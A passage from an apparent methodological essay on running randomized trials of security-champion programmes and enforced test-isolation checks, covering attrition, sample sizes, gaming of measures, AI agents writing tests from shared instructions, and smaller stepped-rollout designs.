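Some champions will leave during the trial, and reorganisations will move their teammates to other teams. The company should still analyse each team in the group to which it was first assigned, because losing champions is one of the drawbacks of a champions programme. It can recruit the second most nominated person as a deputy, and ask champions to log what they do. Santos and colleagues want future trials to record champions' activities, since otherwise a poor result could mean either that champions don't work or that they never started the work. If a tenth of the engineers are likely to drop out, the company needs to enrol 476 ÷ 0.9, or about 529, to end with 476. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends publishing a flow diagram of how many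 people the researchers assigned, followed and analysed, so that readers can see who left and which departments dropped out of the results.

Some staff will game the measure. An engineer who finds the launch software tiresome might run a test on another machine or label it a demonstration. The company can check for this by comparing the number of tests in each group before and during the trial. A sudden fall among the teams with enforced procedures would suggest that tests had moved elsewhere. Software can also distort the data. In San Diego, a Microsoft security program opened links in some of the fake emails, and Ho and colleagues had to remove its clicks from the data. In two of the months, a faulty setting quarantined nearly all the emails meant for one of the untrained groups.

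AI agents pose a newer problem for such comparisons. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026. If agents also set up tests, a champion could add one line to her team's shared agent instructions, and every later test would include the check. The team's figures would rise sharply even though no engineer had changed their habits. That might be excellent for safety, but the gain would last only until someone rewrote the instructions. If other teams copied the file, the check would also spread to the comparison group in an afternoon.

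Shared instructions also make teammates' results more alike. In the extreme case, where one file decides whether a team's tests include the check, ρ is 1 and ten engineers provide only as much information as one. The trial would then need 328 teams per group. At a minimum, the company should record whether a person or an agent launched each test and report the results separately.

Banning agents for the length of the trial would probably fail. METR (2026) paid developers to do some of their tasks, chosen at random, without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to join the study.

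### A weaker design for small organisations

A small laboratory can randomise individual tests instead of teams. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a simulated coin toss determined whether developers could use AI on each task. A laboratory's launch software could likewise require the isolation check before a random half of the tests and only record whether anyone ran it before the rest. If the requirement raised adherence from 50% to 95%, a few dozen tests would be enough to detect the increase.

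This design can't measure a champion's effect, because nobody can remove her influence for every second test. It may also understate the effect of the procedure, since an engineer who has to run the check on Monday may run it unprompted on Tuesday.

To test champions, the laboratory can use a small stepped rollout, starting one team's champion every two months in random order. Four teams can start in 24 orders. If adherence follows the actual order more closely than any of the other 23, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 24, or about 4%. Three teams have only six possible orders, so their results could not reach the 5% level.

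The laboratory would almost certainly miss a gain of 10 points. Even a clear result would apply only to the four champions in the test, one of whom might be unusually persuasive. The laboratory could not tell whether a volunteer would have done as well, or whether the gain would last after a champion left.

Small laboratories could run the same trial and pool their results. Ten laboratories with ten teams each would have 100 teams, enough to compare teams that have champions with teams that don't, but each laboratory would have to show the others how often its engineers skip the check.
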